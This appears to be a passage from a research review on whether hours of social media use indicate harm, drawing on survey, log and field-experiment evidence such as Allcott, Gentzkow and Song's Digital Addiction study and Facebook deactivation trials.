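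There is some evidence that this happens. Parry and colleagues cite a study in which the size of people's errors was related to their wellbeing. Among the 495 US adolescents, social media addiction scores were more strongly linked to reported use (coefficient 0.15) than to logged use (0.06). Symptoms such as anxiety and low mood were associated with reported use over the past year but not with logged use. *Mindsets Matter* (Ernala, Burke and colleagues, 2022) found that people's beliefs about Facebook affected the link between time spent and wellbeing more when time was self-reported than when it came from server logs.

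Logs have errors too. Parry and colleagues warn that some tracking tools may count an app running in the background as active use, and that people may behave differently when they know someone is tracking them. If Ines falls asleep with autoplay on, her phone may record another two hours of viewing. Parry and colleagues still recommend logs in almost all cases, because errors in logs are probably smaller than errors in memory.

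### What a daily total hides

Even an accurate total of time spent leaves out most of what a clinician would want to know. Three hours could be two long sessions or ninety two-minute visits. Short visits suggest a checking habit, perhaps prompted by notifications. Long sessions may mean that someone has trouble stopping, which autoplay could make worse. The pattern of use therefore helps researchers decide which feature to test.

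Counting visits requires a rule about when one ends. In a study of its users, Facebook counted a new session whenever someone returned after at least 60 seconds away, so a person who left for a minute to answer the door had two sessions. Facebook also counted how many different hours of the day each person used the site, which is less sensitive to brief interruptions.

The time of day matters mainly because of sleep. Attorney General Lynn Fitch's (2024) summary of Mississippi's lawsuit against Meta cites a company data scientist who looked at charts of teenagers' use and learned only that they were very keen on Instagram at 11 p.m., probably past their bedtime. Daily totals would not have shown this. The European Commission has named minors' use at night and how often people open an app as possible indicators of compulsive use.

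Totals also don't show what people do online. *Connected but at Risk* (Marano, Lisci and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on young people, suggests that contact with close friends may improve wellbeing, while browsing strangers' posts may lead to isolation or unflattering comparisons. *Beyond social media time*, a survey of 1,364 adolescents, found no significant link between time on social media and suicidal thoughts after adjusting for depression, physical complaints and private self-disclosure online. Self-disclosure was still linked with suicidal thoughts after similar adjustment.

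Feed logs don't record what the user would otherwise have been doing. Three hours of videos might replace television, homework or sleep, or nothing if the person watches while ironing. To find out, researchers also need time diaries or sleep trackers.

Chmiel, Cieśluk and Znajdek (2026), in *Loneliness and Problematic Social Media Use Among Adolescents*, asked 206 Polish secondary school students about several of these patterns and compared how well each predicted scores on the Bergen scale. They used standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.4 means that people who are one standard deviation higher on the predictor score 0.4 standard deviations higher on the outcome, if the other predictors are equal. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people typically differ from the average.)

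Using social media while doing other things had a coefficient of 0.39, compared with 0.18 for daily hours and 0.12 for time of day. Hours mattered in this sample, but multitasking mattered about twice as much. This may be partly because the Bergen scale has an item on damage to work or studies, and students who scroll while they study are likely to report such damage.

### The argument from high use to harm

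People who infer harm from hours rarely spell out the inference. It needs four premises:

1. Measurement: this person really does use the system a lot.
2. Association: people who use it more are worse off on average.
3. Causation: the use makes them worse off, and the association doesn't arise in some other way.
4. Application: harm is common enough among heavy users that we can presume it in this one.

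If all four premises are true, the person's use is probably harming them. A good log can establish the measurement premise, but the others need different kinds of evidence, and a study may strongly support one of them without bearing on the rest.

### Whether heavier users are worse off

If high use and problematic use were the same thing, the same factors should predict both. *Prolonged social media use is not fundamentally problematic* (Zsila, Bognár and Shabahang, 2026) tested this with a survey of 807 Hungarian adults, with answers weighted to match the national population. Participants reported their time on social media, which averaged 1.9 hours a day, and completed the Bergen scale. They also answered questions about how they used social media, how often they compared themselves with others, and how lonely and distressed they felt.

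The table gives the standardised coefficients. Those in brackets were not statistically significant.

| Predictor | Hours a day | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Active use, such as commenting | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Passive use, such as reading discussions | 0.18 | (−0.11) |
| Comparing oneself with others | (−0.09) | 0.42 |
| Depression, anxiety and stress | (0.01) | 0.19 |
| Loneliness | (0.10) | (0.06) |
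| Age | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| Variation explained by the model | 16% | 58% |

Distressed people reported more symptoms but not more hours of use, which is hard to explain if hours are a measure of harm. Zsila and colleagues also report almost no correlation (0.02) between hours and symptoms after adjusting for the model's predictors. The unadjusted correlation was probably higher, because young people and active users had both more hours and more symptoms.

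The survey measured everything at the same time, so it can't show whether distress or symptoms came first. Participants also estimated their own daily hours on social media in six broad bands, and the researchers counted anyone above six hours as six. They couldn't distinguish people who spend seven hours a day from those who spend twelve, though the heaviest users matter most to the argument.

Lehenbauer-Baum and colleagues found that weekly hours predicted Bergen scores, but not once the analysis included people's motives and their judgements of their own use. The strongest predictor was using social media to escape or manage feelings, with a coefficient of 0.44. The Bergen scale includes an item on such use, and removing that item weakened the link but did not eliminate it.

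Adjustments like these can also hide a real effect of hours of use. Suppose spending long hours on an app leads someone to rely on it for comfort, which then makes it harder to stop. An analysis that compares only equally reliant people would miss this effect.

The average association between use and general wellbeing is small. Marano and colleagues cite analyses of several large datasets in which digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. According to *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students*, studies that use logs typically find low correlations or none. Heavier users seem slightly worse off in many samples, but the difference is too small to infer much about any one user.

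### Addictive use and screen time in US adolescents

A study that follows people over time can at least show which problem came first. In *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 4,285 US children who were about ten at the start. Two, three and four years later, the children answered questions about addictive use of social media, phones and video games, such as whether they had tried to use an app less and couldn't. The researchers grouped the children by how their scores changed.

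According to *Screen "addiction" and mental health*, by the newsletter Techno Sapiens and the child psychologist Cara Goodwin, 10% of the children had high scores for social media and 31% had rising scores. Children with rising scores were 2.14 times as likely to show suicidal behaviour as those whose scores stayed low, and children with high scores were 2.39 times as likely. Total screen time at the start of the study was not associated with these outcomes.

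About 5% of the whole sample showed suicidal behaviour. Together with the risk ratios, this implies a rate of roughly 3% to 4% in the low group and 7% to 8% in each of the other two. The increase is serious, but more than nine in ten children with high or rising scores showed no suicidal behaviour.

The researchers' own institutions drew a strong conclusion about total screen time. The title of Weill Cornell Medicine's *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time* denies a link between total screen time and suicide risk, and Columbia University Irving Medical Center said the results "do not support prevention focusing on total screen time".

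Xiao and colleagues compared screen time at about age ten with addictive use at about twelve to fourteen. Techno Sapiens and Goodwin point out that the children averaged seven minutes of social media a day at ten and seventy minutes at fourteen. The result shows that early screen time poorly predicts later problems, but not that four hours a day on a feed at fourteen is harmless.

Other analyses of the same cohort did find links with hours. *Digital Media Use and Screen Time Exposure Among Youths*, a review, describes an analysis of 11,633 children in which each extra daily hour of screen time was associated with 9% higher odds of suicidal behaviour two years later. If the increases multiply, four extra hours would be associated with about 41% higher odds (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), well below the doubling for addictive use. A larger sample is more likely to detect a modest effect. *Adolescent screen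 time, anxiety/depression, and alcohol/e-cigarette use* grouped the adolescents by their hours over three years and found a link between social media use and depression, especially in the high-use groups, but no link with anxiety.

The finding on addictive use is also open to question. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at addictive screen use*, the Cambridge psychologist Amy Orben suggests that weak self-control could cause both the reported problems with technology and poor mental health. Lisa Henderson, a psychologist at York, notes that children at risk of mental health problems may turn to screens, which could then make those problems worse. As with the older symptom scales, an item on using social media to forget about problems may account for some of the link.

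### Facebook's own study

A platform can compare people's answers with complete records of what they did on its service. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (Cheng, Burke and Davis, 2019) surveyed 20,505 US Facebook users in May 2018 and matched their answers with the company's server logs for the previous four weeks. Use counted as problematic if a person reported serious harm to sleep, relationships, work or life in general, together with either very little control over their time or strong concern about missing posts. This is close to the working definition, except that concern about missing posts could take the place of lost control.

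By this standard, 3.1% of US users had problematic use. They spent 21.6% more time on Facebook than similar users without a problem, but time spent overlapped heavily between the two groups. If users from the two groups were paired at random, the one with a problem would have spent more time on the site in only about 58% of pairs, assuming time followed a bell curve of the same width in both groups. Women in the sample spent 16% more time on the site than men, yet men were 1.4 times as likely to report a problem.

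The two groups differed more in other logged behaviour. Users with a problem sent 63% more messages than other users and were 2.6 times as likely to have temporarily deactivated their accounts. A greater share of their sessions fell between midnight and 4 a.m. They also rated their time on Facebook as 9% more valuable than other users did.

The problematic-use group in Cheng and colleagues' study probably spent about 12% more time in the News Feed than other users did. The News Feed took up a 7.7% smaller share of the group's time, but their total time on Facebook was 21.6% higher (roughly, 1.216 × 0.923 ≈ 1.12). The smaller share was part of the reason Cheng and colleagues thought their results contradicted the idea that problematic use consists of hours of unintentional scrolling. The pattern might also be quite different on TikTok, since Facebook in 2018 was mainly a way to keep up with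 friends.

In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Facebook documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked. According to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Reportedly Aware of 'Problematic Issue' Of Usage* (2021), the documents showed that about one in eight users reported compulsive use that affected their sleep, work or relationships, and that in 2019 the company had disbanded the team working on the problem. Raychoudhury (2021) replied for Meta in *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* that the research had continued. She wrote that a later study found more problematic use than an earlier one because it used a wider definition, which also covered guilt about using social media.

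One in eight is about four times 3.1%, but both figures may be correct measures of different things. Meta's *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), the company's annotated version of the leaked study, says the study's questions presumed a negative experience, which may have inflated the estimate. It also says the study couldn't show whether Facebook disrupted people's sleep or people used Facebook because they couldn't sleep. This objection about causation is correct, though it suits Meta, and it applies equally to the study the company chose to publish.

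Some of the leaked figures need careful reading. Facebook pointed out that the 30% who said Instagram made problematic use worse were 30% of those who had already reported the problem, not of all users. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, however, describes an internal finding that people felt less depressed and anxious after a week without Facebook. The disclosures therefore matter a good deal for judging what the company knew, but they add little evidence that hours of use alone indicate harm.

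### Whether the use causes the harm

In Facebook's survey, people who had been through a breakup in the past two months were 2.4 times as likely to report problematic use. After a breakup, people may have more free time in the evenings and may spend it looking at their ex's profile. Heavy use may also have contributed to the breakup, or the breakup may have made people feel more negative about everything, including Facebook.

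Heavy and light users may also differ long before they use social media much. Grund and Luciana (2025), in *Prospective Predictors of Adolescent Screen Time and Problematic Screen Use*, studied children at nine or ten, when most of them used screens very little. Those who scored higher on urgency, a tendency to act rashly when emotional, spent more hours on screens at twelve to fifteen. Impulsive children may well have a harder adolescence with or without a phone, so a comparison of heavy and light users is partly a comparison of more and less impulsive children.

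*Associations of time spent on different types of digital media*, a study of Swedish adolescents, describes a "chicken or egg" debate about whether heavy use or harm comes first, though it also cites growing evidence that heavy use can. Randomised experiments that cut some people's use are a better test than surveys, because chance decides who uses less.

### The case for taking hours seriously

Several large studies have found more harm at higher levels of use. The review that described the 11,633 children also covers a Danish study of 28,613 adolescents. Girls with at least six hours of daily screen time had a risk ratio of 1.67 for suicidal thoughts, and that much screen time was associated with suicide attempts in both sexes. In data on more than 200,000 US adolescents, those who spent over three hours a day on electronic devices were 34% more likely to report at least one suicide-related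 outcome than those who spent an hour or less.

In a dose-response relationship, harm rises with the amount of exposure. This is some evidence of causation, because a harmful exposure would produce that pattern, but it isn't decisive. If misery drove screen use, the most miserable adolescents would also use screens the most. A British study in the same review found more self-harm and depressive symptoms among girls who spent over three hours a day on social media, but no such link among boys.

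Long hours of use can cause harm more directly when they cut into sleep. If Ines watches until two and has to be up at seven, she gets at most five hours' sleep, whatever her motives and however much she enjoys the videos. She might have lain awake anyway. Marano and colleagues suggest that night-time use may affect mood and thinking through lost sleep.

The same reasoning applies to the rest of the day, and it becomes stronger as the hours rise. A student who needs eight hours for sleep, eight for school and homework, and three for meals, washing and travel has five left. Three hours on a feed would fit but leave little time for friends or sport. Eight hours would fit only if the student watched during other activities. Very high use is therefore fairly good evidence that the feed has displaced something else, though the loss may be minor, such as less conversation at dinner.

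Small average effects can also matter in a large population. Suppose social media lowers adolescents' wellbeing by 0.06 of a standard deviation, which hardly anyone would notice in themselves. Suppose also that wellbeing follows a bell curve and that, without social media, the worst-off 5% would be in serious distress. Shifting the whole curve down by 0.06 of a standard deviation would raise that share to about 5.65%. In a country with ten million adolescents, that is about 65,000 more adolescents.

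In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that a large number of people at slightly raised risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. This is a good reason for governments to care about small effects, provided that the use of recommender systems causes them.

An average can also hide harm concentrated in some groups. *Why Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski Should Not Be Used* criticises three articles that people often cite as evidence that social media doesn't harm adolescents. It objects, among other things, that they combine different groups and technologies, which could hide harm to some groups. The objection is sound, though researchers who look at enough subgroups will find apparent harm in some of them by chance.

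These arguments may justify reducing use across a population, but they don't make hours a good test of harm in one person. The number of cigarettes someone smokes is a fair measure of their dose of smoke because cigarettes are much alike, whereas hours on a feed vary far more in what they contain and what they replace. If the harm comes mainly from use after midnight, a two-hour daily limit might not reduce it, because people could save those hours for bedtime.

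### From the average to one person

Suppose 10,000 people use a feed, and 5% of them have problematic use. Of those with problematic use, 60% spend more than three hours a day on the feed, compared with 20% of other users. In this invented example, high use is a fairly informative sign of problematic use.

| | Over three hours | Three hours or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic use | 300 | 200 | 500 |
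| No problematic use | 1,900 | 7,600 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,200 | 7,800 | 10,000 |

A three-hour threshold flags 2,200 people, of whom 300, or about 14%, have a problem. It misses another 200 people who have one. Someone over the threshold is nearly three times as likely to have a problem as the average user, but still probably doesn't have one because the problem is rare, as it was in the school example.

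Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more people with a problem. If 20% of those with a problem and 2% of the rest exceed six hours, a six-hour threshold flags 290 people. About 34% of those flagged have a problem, but the threshold misses 400 of the 500 people who have one.

The proportion of flagged people who have a problem also depends on how common problematic use is in the group. Suppose half the patients at a clinic have problematic use, and the three-hour threshold still flags 60 of every 100 patients with a problem and 20 of every 100 without. Of the 80 flagged, 60 (75%) have a problem. A clinician who relies on hours of use may therefore be right about most flagged patients but badly wrong about children outside the clinic, where problematic use is less common.

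Real logs may separate people with and without a problem less well than this. If the two groups' bell curves were as close together as those in Facebook's study, and 20% of people without a problem still exceeded the threshold, only about 29% of those with a problem would exceed it. Among the people above the threshold, 7% would have a problem, compared with 5% of all users.

A follow-up question can identify people with a problem more accurately than a better threshold can. Suppose researchers ask the 2,200 people whose use exceeds three hours whether they have repeatedly tried and failed to cut down. If 80% of those with a problem and 10% of the others say yes, the yes answers come from 240 people with a problem and 190 without, so about 56% of those who say yes have a problem.

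### What high use is good for

A threshold on hours is a reasonable first screen if someone then asks the people it flags about control and harm. It takes almost no effort, because the phone already records the hours, and it can pick up people who would never describe their use as a problem. It would be a bad basis for a diagnosis or for locking accounts, since about 86% of the people it flagged in the main example had no problem. A clinician would also need another way to find the 200 people in that example who had a problem but fell below the threshold.

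High use can also be a reason to suspect a problem, especially when it is new. If a teenager goes from one hour a day to five within a month, with most of it after midnight, a parent has good reason to ask why. The cause might be bullying, a breakup or the start of the school holidays.

Hours of use are most directly useful for measuring exposure. If one video in a hundred on a feed promotes extreme dieting, someone who watches 300 videos a day sees about three of them daily, while someone who watches 30 sees about one every three days. A regulator needs figures like these to judge how many people a design could affect and how often. But exposure to a possible cause isn't evidence of its effect, since someone may scroll past all three videos without being affected.

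High use alone can't establish that a person has lost control, that their use has harmed their life, or that the ranking is responsible. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both spend three hours a day on the feed, but only Daniel meant to stop after half an hour. That difference might never appear in a usage log, and measuring it requires finding out what he intended before he opened the app.

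## Measuring loss of self-control with field experiments

Researchers can test whether Daniel expects to have trouble limiting his time on the app without asking him whether he is addicted. On Sunday, they offer him a tool that will close the app on Tuesday after half an hour. If he expects to stop by then anyway, the tool is no use to him, and it would be a nuisance if a friend posted from hospital. If he sets it all the same, he presumably expects to want more time on Tuesday than he now thinks he should have. This is a better test than asking him on Sunday how long he means to spend on the app that week, because stating a plan doesn't commit him to it, and he may give the figure he thinks he ought to give.

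Economists call a tool like this a commitment device, a way for people to restrict their own later choices. Laibson's (2018) lecture slides give the example of removing a distracting app from an iPad. The test's main weakness, according to the slides, is that it misses naive people, who don't expect to break their resolutions and so would not choose to bind themselves. Researchers can find these people by comparing what they predict they will do with what they then do.

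### How the experiment worked

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) used both methods in *Digital Addiction*. In spring 2020, they recruited American adults aged 18 to 64 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phones or social media. Participants had to use an Android phone and install Phone Dashboard, an app built for the study, which checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. The analysis covers 1,933 people with an average age of 34. They spent an average of 153 minutes a day on the six apps studied: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The study did not include TikTok.

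The experiment had four stages:

1. For three weeks, Phone Dashboard only recorded use.
2. In early May, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants the option of setting time limits. They also told a random 25% that they would be paid to use the six apps less, starting three weeks later.
3. The payments ran for three weeks. People earned $50 for each hour by which their daily average fell below a personal benchmark, up to $150, which works out at $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps.
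4. The payments stopped, and Phone Dashboard recorded use for another six weeks. The limits remained available.

The researchers drew the two groups independently, so some people had both the payment and the limits, and others had neither.

People in the limits group could set a daily maximum for each app, or none. Any change took effect the next day. Once the time ran out, the phone blocked the app. Most people could then give themselves more time, some only after a wait of up to twenty minutes, but a fifth of the group could not.

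In three of the surveys, participants also predicted their future use of the apps. The researchers first reminded them of their recent use, and offered a small reward if a randomly chosen prediction was within fifteen minutes of their actual use.

| Comparison | Difference in minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Paid group, during the three weeks before payment began | −5 |
| Paid group, during the three weeks of payment | −56 |
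| Paid group, one to three weeks after payment ended | −19 |
| Paid group, four to six weeks after payment ended | −12 |
| Group with limits, average over twelve weeks | −22 |
| Actual use minus predicted use, among people with neither | +6 |

### What each result shows

The 56-minute drop, 39% of the control group's use, shows that people would give up much of their time on these apps for $2.50 an hour. That alone is not evidence of a self-control problem, because many people would give up an hour of television for the same amount without regretting the hours they still watched.

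The 19- and 12-minute reductions are more informative because people were no longer being paid to use the apps less. Using the apps less in one month led people to use them less in the next, which is evidence of habit formation. Allcott and colleagues note that other processes could produce the same pattern. For example, people might have learned that they didn't miss the apps much, or their online friendships might have lapsed. The model counts these processes as habit formation too.

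People also knew that their use was habit-forming, but they seem to have largely ignored this when deciding what to do. They correctly predicted that the effect of the payments would continue after the payments ended, and if anything they overestimated how long it would last. Someone who acted on this knowledge would have started cutting down before the payments began, since a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. In the three weeks before the payments, the paid group cut only about 5 minutes a day, mostly just after they heard about the bonus. In the second half of that period they cut 2 minutes a day, compared with the 16 that the model predicts for people who take full account of habit.

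The limits are the main evidence about self-control. Nobody paid participants to set them, yet 89% set a binding limit at some point, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. A limit counted as binding if it would have reduced the person's use on at least one day of the baseline period, which is a lenient standard. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. They would have little reason to pay for a restriction on themselves unless they expected to use more than they wanted to without it.

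The limits people chose would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day if they had kept to them strictly. Their use fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because they gave themselves extensions. About 12 of those 22 minutes went to other apps on the same phone, and participants estimated that another 4 went to the six services on other devices. Total screen time may therefore have fallen by only about 6 minutes a day. This shift in use matters less if people moved to apps they were happier to use, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

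The control group's predictions were too low in every survey, by about 4% on average, even though their use was fairly steady and the researchers had just reminded them of it. This indicates that people were only partly aware of their self-control problem. If they had been fully aware, their predictions should have been right on average, and if they had been fully unaware, they would have had no reason to set limits.

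### How the model gets to 31%

The limits cut use by 16%, about half the figure for which the paper is best known. The rest comes from habit. Temptation makes people use the apps more today, which strengthens the habit and raises their use next month as well. A simplified version of the model has two equations, with each period lasting three weeks:

x = d + g + λs

next period's s = ρ(s + x)

Here x is use in minutes a day and s is the "habit stock", a running total of past use that gradually fades. The amount d is what the person would choose in advance if they had no habit, and g is the extra use caused by temptation. Because temptation is felt only in the moment, it works much like the present bias described earlier. The parameter λ is how strongly the habit stock raises use, and ρ is how much of the stock remains in the next period.

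The experiment supplies a value for each of these:

- **Temptation.** In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes. If they removed all temptation, g = 24.3.
- **Habit.** Payment lowered use by 55.9 minutes in one period, and use was still 19.2 minutes lower in the next, so λρ = 19.2/55.9 ≈ 0.34. One period later it was 12.3 minutes lower. The equations imply that 12.3 = 0.34 × 19.2 + ρ × 19.2, which gives ρ ≈ 0.30 and therefore λ ≈ 1.15.

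If someone's use stays the same from one period to the next, the habit stock settles at ρx/(1 − ρ). Substituting that into the first equation gives

x = (d + g) / (1 − λρ/(1 − ρ)) ≈ (d + g) / 0.51.

Dividing by 0.51 nearly doubles everything, so 24 minutes of temptation become about 48 minutes of use. Since average use was 153 minutes, d + g must be about 78, and d about 54. The model can then predict average use with temptation or habit removed:

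| | With habit | Without habit |
|---|---|---|
| With temptation | 153 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Without temptation | 105 minutes | 54 minutes |

Removing temptation but leaving habit in place reduces app use from 153 to 105 minutes a day, a fall of 31%.

### What the 31% does and does not measure

The effect of self-control problems varies too much for the average to describe any one person reliably. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, that these problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Ruth would presumably be in the lower group and Daniel in the higher one, although their logs show the same three hours.

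The 31% figure is an average across users, so it does not show what share of them are addicted. It could arise if everyone overused the apps by a similar amount, or if a minority overused them heavily and the rest not at all. The model also has no threshold above which a person counts as addicted.

The 48-minute estimate doesn't measure harm either, since someone may spend that much longer than planned and lose very little if the alternative was only slightly better. Allcott and colleagues put the loss at roughly $4.62 per person over three weeks, or 22 cents a day, though they warn that their data can't show how the effects of a lighter habit would build up over a longer time. The experiment provides evidence on the control part of the working definition, but functional impairment and marked distress need other measures.

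The experiment also did not test the effect of ranking, because it did not change anyone's feed. Participants could have had just as much trouble with a chronological feed, or with messages from friends.

Including web browsers makes this harder to judge. Allcott and colleagues describe their result as a share of "social media use", but the total covers five social and video apps plus everything participants did in a phone browser, which could include reading the news, shopping or looking up a bus timetable. Browsers took up 44 minutes a day, second only to Facebook, though their exact share is uncertain because the paper's averages for individual apps add up to more than its total. The limits people set would have removed about 10 minutes a day of browsing, compared with 20 of Facebook. Including browsers made sense, because someone locked out of the Facebook app can open Facebook on the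 web. But Phone Dashboard did not record what was on the screen, so nobody can now separate time spent on recommended posts from other browsing.

Asking people whether they wanted to cut down predicted who would benefit from the payments and the limits better than their hours of use did. The researchers combined participants' answers about addiction symptoms, wellbeing and whether they wanted to use their phones less into a single score. The payments and the limits improved this score about as much for light users as for heavy ones. The improvement was two to three times as large for people who had started out with more symptoms or a stronger wish to cut down as for other participants.

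### How far to trust the estimate

The weakest step is doubling the estimate to account for habit. If habit amplifies temptation, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, from 24 minutes a day at the start to 19 in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Either explanation is possible, but the experiment directly measured a reduction of about 22 minutes a day, and the remaining 26 come from the model.

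Other assumptions give a higher figure. The main estimate assumes that the limits removed all temptation, but they clearly did not, since people kept granting themselves extensions. The group with limits still wanted to reduce their phone use by 9.5%, compared with 15% in the group without. That suggests the limits removed only a little over a third of the problem. Correcting for this raises the estimated effect of temptation from 48 minutes to 123, or about 80% of all use, which is hard to believe of people who mostly said their phones made their lives better. Allcott and colleagues' alternative calculations, in the paper's appendix, give effects from 43 to 127 minutes. Even with the main assumptions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 34 to 75 minutes, or from 22% to 49% of use, so "roughly a third" is a fair summary of the main estimate, but "31%" is too precise.

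Participants may also have set limits because the researchers seemed to want them to (a demand effect). The surveys walked them through setting limits and encouraged them to choose ones that matched their stated ideal. Before that, only 23% had said they were moderately or very interested in limiting their apps. *Who Chooses Commitment?*, by Carrera, Royer and colleagues, gives a further reason for caution. In its experiment with 1,248 people on gym attendance, many took up contracts to exercise, but take-up partly reflected mistaken beliefs and unreliable judgements of what the contracts were worth.

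Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept the limits for weeks, whereas the gym study offered an unfamiliar contract once. They add that people who set tighter limits also reported more addiction symptoms and a stronger wish to cut down, though the correlations are modest (0.24 and 0.22, respectively). The participants' persistence is the better argument, since few people would put up with a blocked app for twelve weeks to please a researcher. Some may have kept a limit only because they never got round to removing it, but that wouldn't explain why they were willing to pay for it.

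The sample was unusual too. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the advertisements clicked on them, and those who joined had to let an app monitor their phones. Two-thirds had a college degree, compared with 30% of US adults. The researchers also excluded people who already used an app to limit their phone use, about 5% of the sample, and some of those probably had the most trouble controlling their use. Reweighting the sample to look more like the US population raises the estimate slightly, to 52 minutes a day, but weights for age and education can't correct for other differences between people who volunteer and people who don't.

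The data are more than six years old and come from the first months of the pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more. It isn't clear which way this biased the results. Participants recalled that in 2019 they had wanted to cut down more, but also that their phones had done more to improve their lives. Feeds have since changed a great deal, and Allcott and colleagues suggest that the growth of short-form video may have changed the nature or size of the problem.

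Before Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the economist Ruru Hoong ran a smaller one that also encouraged people to adopt self-control tools and compared their actual smartphone use with their predicted and ideal use. It too found signs of substantial self-control problems. The basic finding is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one sample, though the size of the effect remains unsettled.

### Better limits

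The design of a time limit affects what researchers can learn from it. *Digital Addiction* randomly varied how long people had to wait for an extension, and in a forthcoming study with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer, Allcott and colleagues use this variation to look for a compromise between commitment and flexibility. If temptation fades quickly, a two-minute wait may be enough, because people are then deciding about slightly later use, which tempts them less. Those with a good reason to continue still can.

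A badly chosen limit might even increase use. *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, an article in the newsletter Techno Sapiens, describes an experiment in which people chose a limit of three to four minutes, chose a limit of 10 to 40 seconds, or had no limit. Those with the shorter limit spent less time than those with none, but according to the article, generous limits may lead people to spend more. These brief tasks are very different from three hours of use at home. Still, if a generous limit fails to reduce someone's use, that is only weak evidence that they have no self-control problem.

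### Younger users and short videos

The 2026 brief reports that the main effects were similar among participants under 30, whose average age was 24. The study included nobody under 18, and its method may not work well for adolescents. Allcott and colleagues suggest that teenagers may be more prone to habit, less aware of their own self-control problems, and less settled in their views about how much use is good for them. Ines, who has never tried to cut down, would probably set no limit, but her predictions might be more revealing. If she says every evening that she will stop at midnight but stops at two, there is a gap between her predicted and actual use, whether or not she wants help with it.

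Short videos may widen this gap. *Just One More Clip*, a theoretical paper, argues that short clips make present bias worse because each decision covers less time than the temptation lasts. In a version of the model in Bao's slides, the next few minutes always seem better than they are. Suppose each minute is really worth −1 to the user, but each of the next two minutes always seems to be worth 1.5 more than that, or +0.5. A four-minute video then seems to be worth 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the user declines it. With four one-minute clips, the user chooses again every minute, and the next clip always seems to be worth +0.5. The user therefore watches all four and ends up with −4.

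The users in this model don't foresee that they will keep changing their minds, so they wouldn't ask for a limit. If real users of short-video apps are like them, an experiment that measures only the demand for limits would miss the problem on the apps where it is worst. Comparing users' predictions with their actual use would reveal it, because these users would repeatedly expect to stop after a clip or two and then keep watching.

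Data from the apps themselves provide less evidence of lost self-control. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found patterns similar to those of traditional addictions, such as substance abuse, in behaviour recorded by recommender systems. But these records don't include users' plans or predictions, so they can't show whether people used the apps more than they intended or expected.

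Researchers could test single features in the same way. Allcott and colleagues propose calling a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if they would choose to keep it. On a Sunday, a researcher could offer people like Daniel a week without autoplay or a week without recommended videos, and see which they accept. If most accepted the week without autoplay but turned down the one without recommendations, autoplay would be the bigger problem for them.

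## Measuring what happens to wellbeing when people use less

Daniel spends two and a half hours a day more on the app than he plans to, but we can't tell from that how much better off he would be if he kept to his plan. One way to find out is to run a reduction trial with people like him. Researchers choose some participants at random to cut down on a service, and compare their wellbeing with that of participants who carry on as usual. The strictest kind of reduction trial is a deactivation experiment, in which people stop using the service altogether for a set period.

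### Choices in designing a trial

Two trials can reach different results without either being wrong, because "using less" can mean several things. Someone who cuts down on an app can keep messaging family and watch fewer videos, but someone who stops using it loses the useful parts too. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German experiment in which people gave up their smartphones for a week, used them for an hour less a day, or carried on as usual. Life satisfaction, depression and anxiety improved in both groups that cut back. Four months later, the benefits were larger and more stable among those who had only reduced their use.

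Researchers also have to decide whether to restrict one app or the whole phone. A participant who gives up TikTok may watch much the same videos on YouTube, while one who gives up mobile internet also loses access to maps and banking. A trial always measures the difference between using the app and doing whatever replaces it, which could be playing five-a-side football or scrolling another feed.

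Trial length matters because the first few days of using less may be unpleasant, and some benefits may take weeks to appear. The choice of outcome matters too, since a person's mood at a given moment can change without any change in their satisfaction with life. The comparison group usually carries on as normal, but researchers can instead ask its members to take a short break, so that everyone experiences leaving.

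### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Allcott and Gentzkow, two of the economists behind *Digital Addiction*, had already run a deactivation experiment in autumn 2018. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would need to leave the site for four weeks. The 61% who would accept less than $102 took part in the experiment. A randomly chosen group of them received $102 to deactivate until just after the midterm elections, and more than 90% complied. The other participants had to deactivate for only 24 hours.

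People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day. They reported spending more time offline, both with friends and family and watching television alone, and less time on other social media. Their overall wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations compared with the control group. They also knew less about recent news, so whether they were better off depends partly on how much that knowledge matters.

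The happiness questions used a scale from 1 to 7. The control group averaged 4.47, and leaving Facebook added 0.12 points. The average gain would be the same if 12 people in every 100 moved up one point and the other 88 stayed where they were.

The researchers also estimated the gain in wellbeing without using the experiment, by comparing heavier and lighter users before the trial. This estimate was about 0.23 standard deviations, more than twice the gain the experiment found, perhaps because lonely or depressed people spend more time on Facebook.

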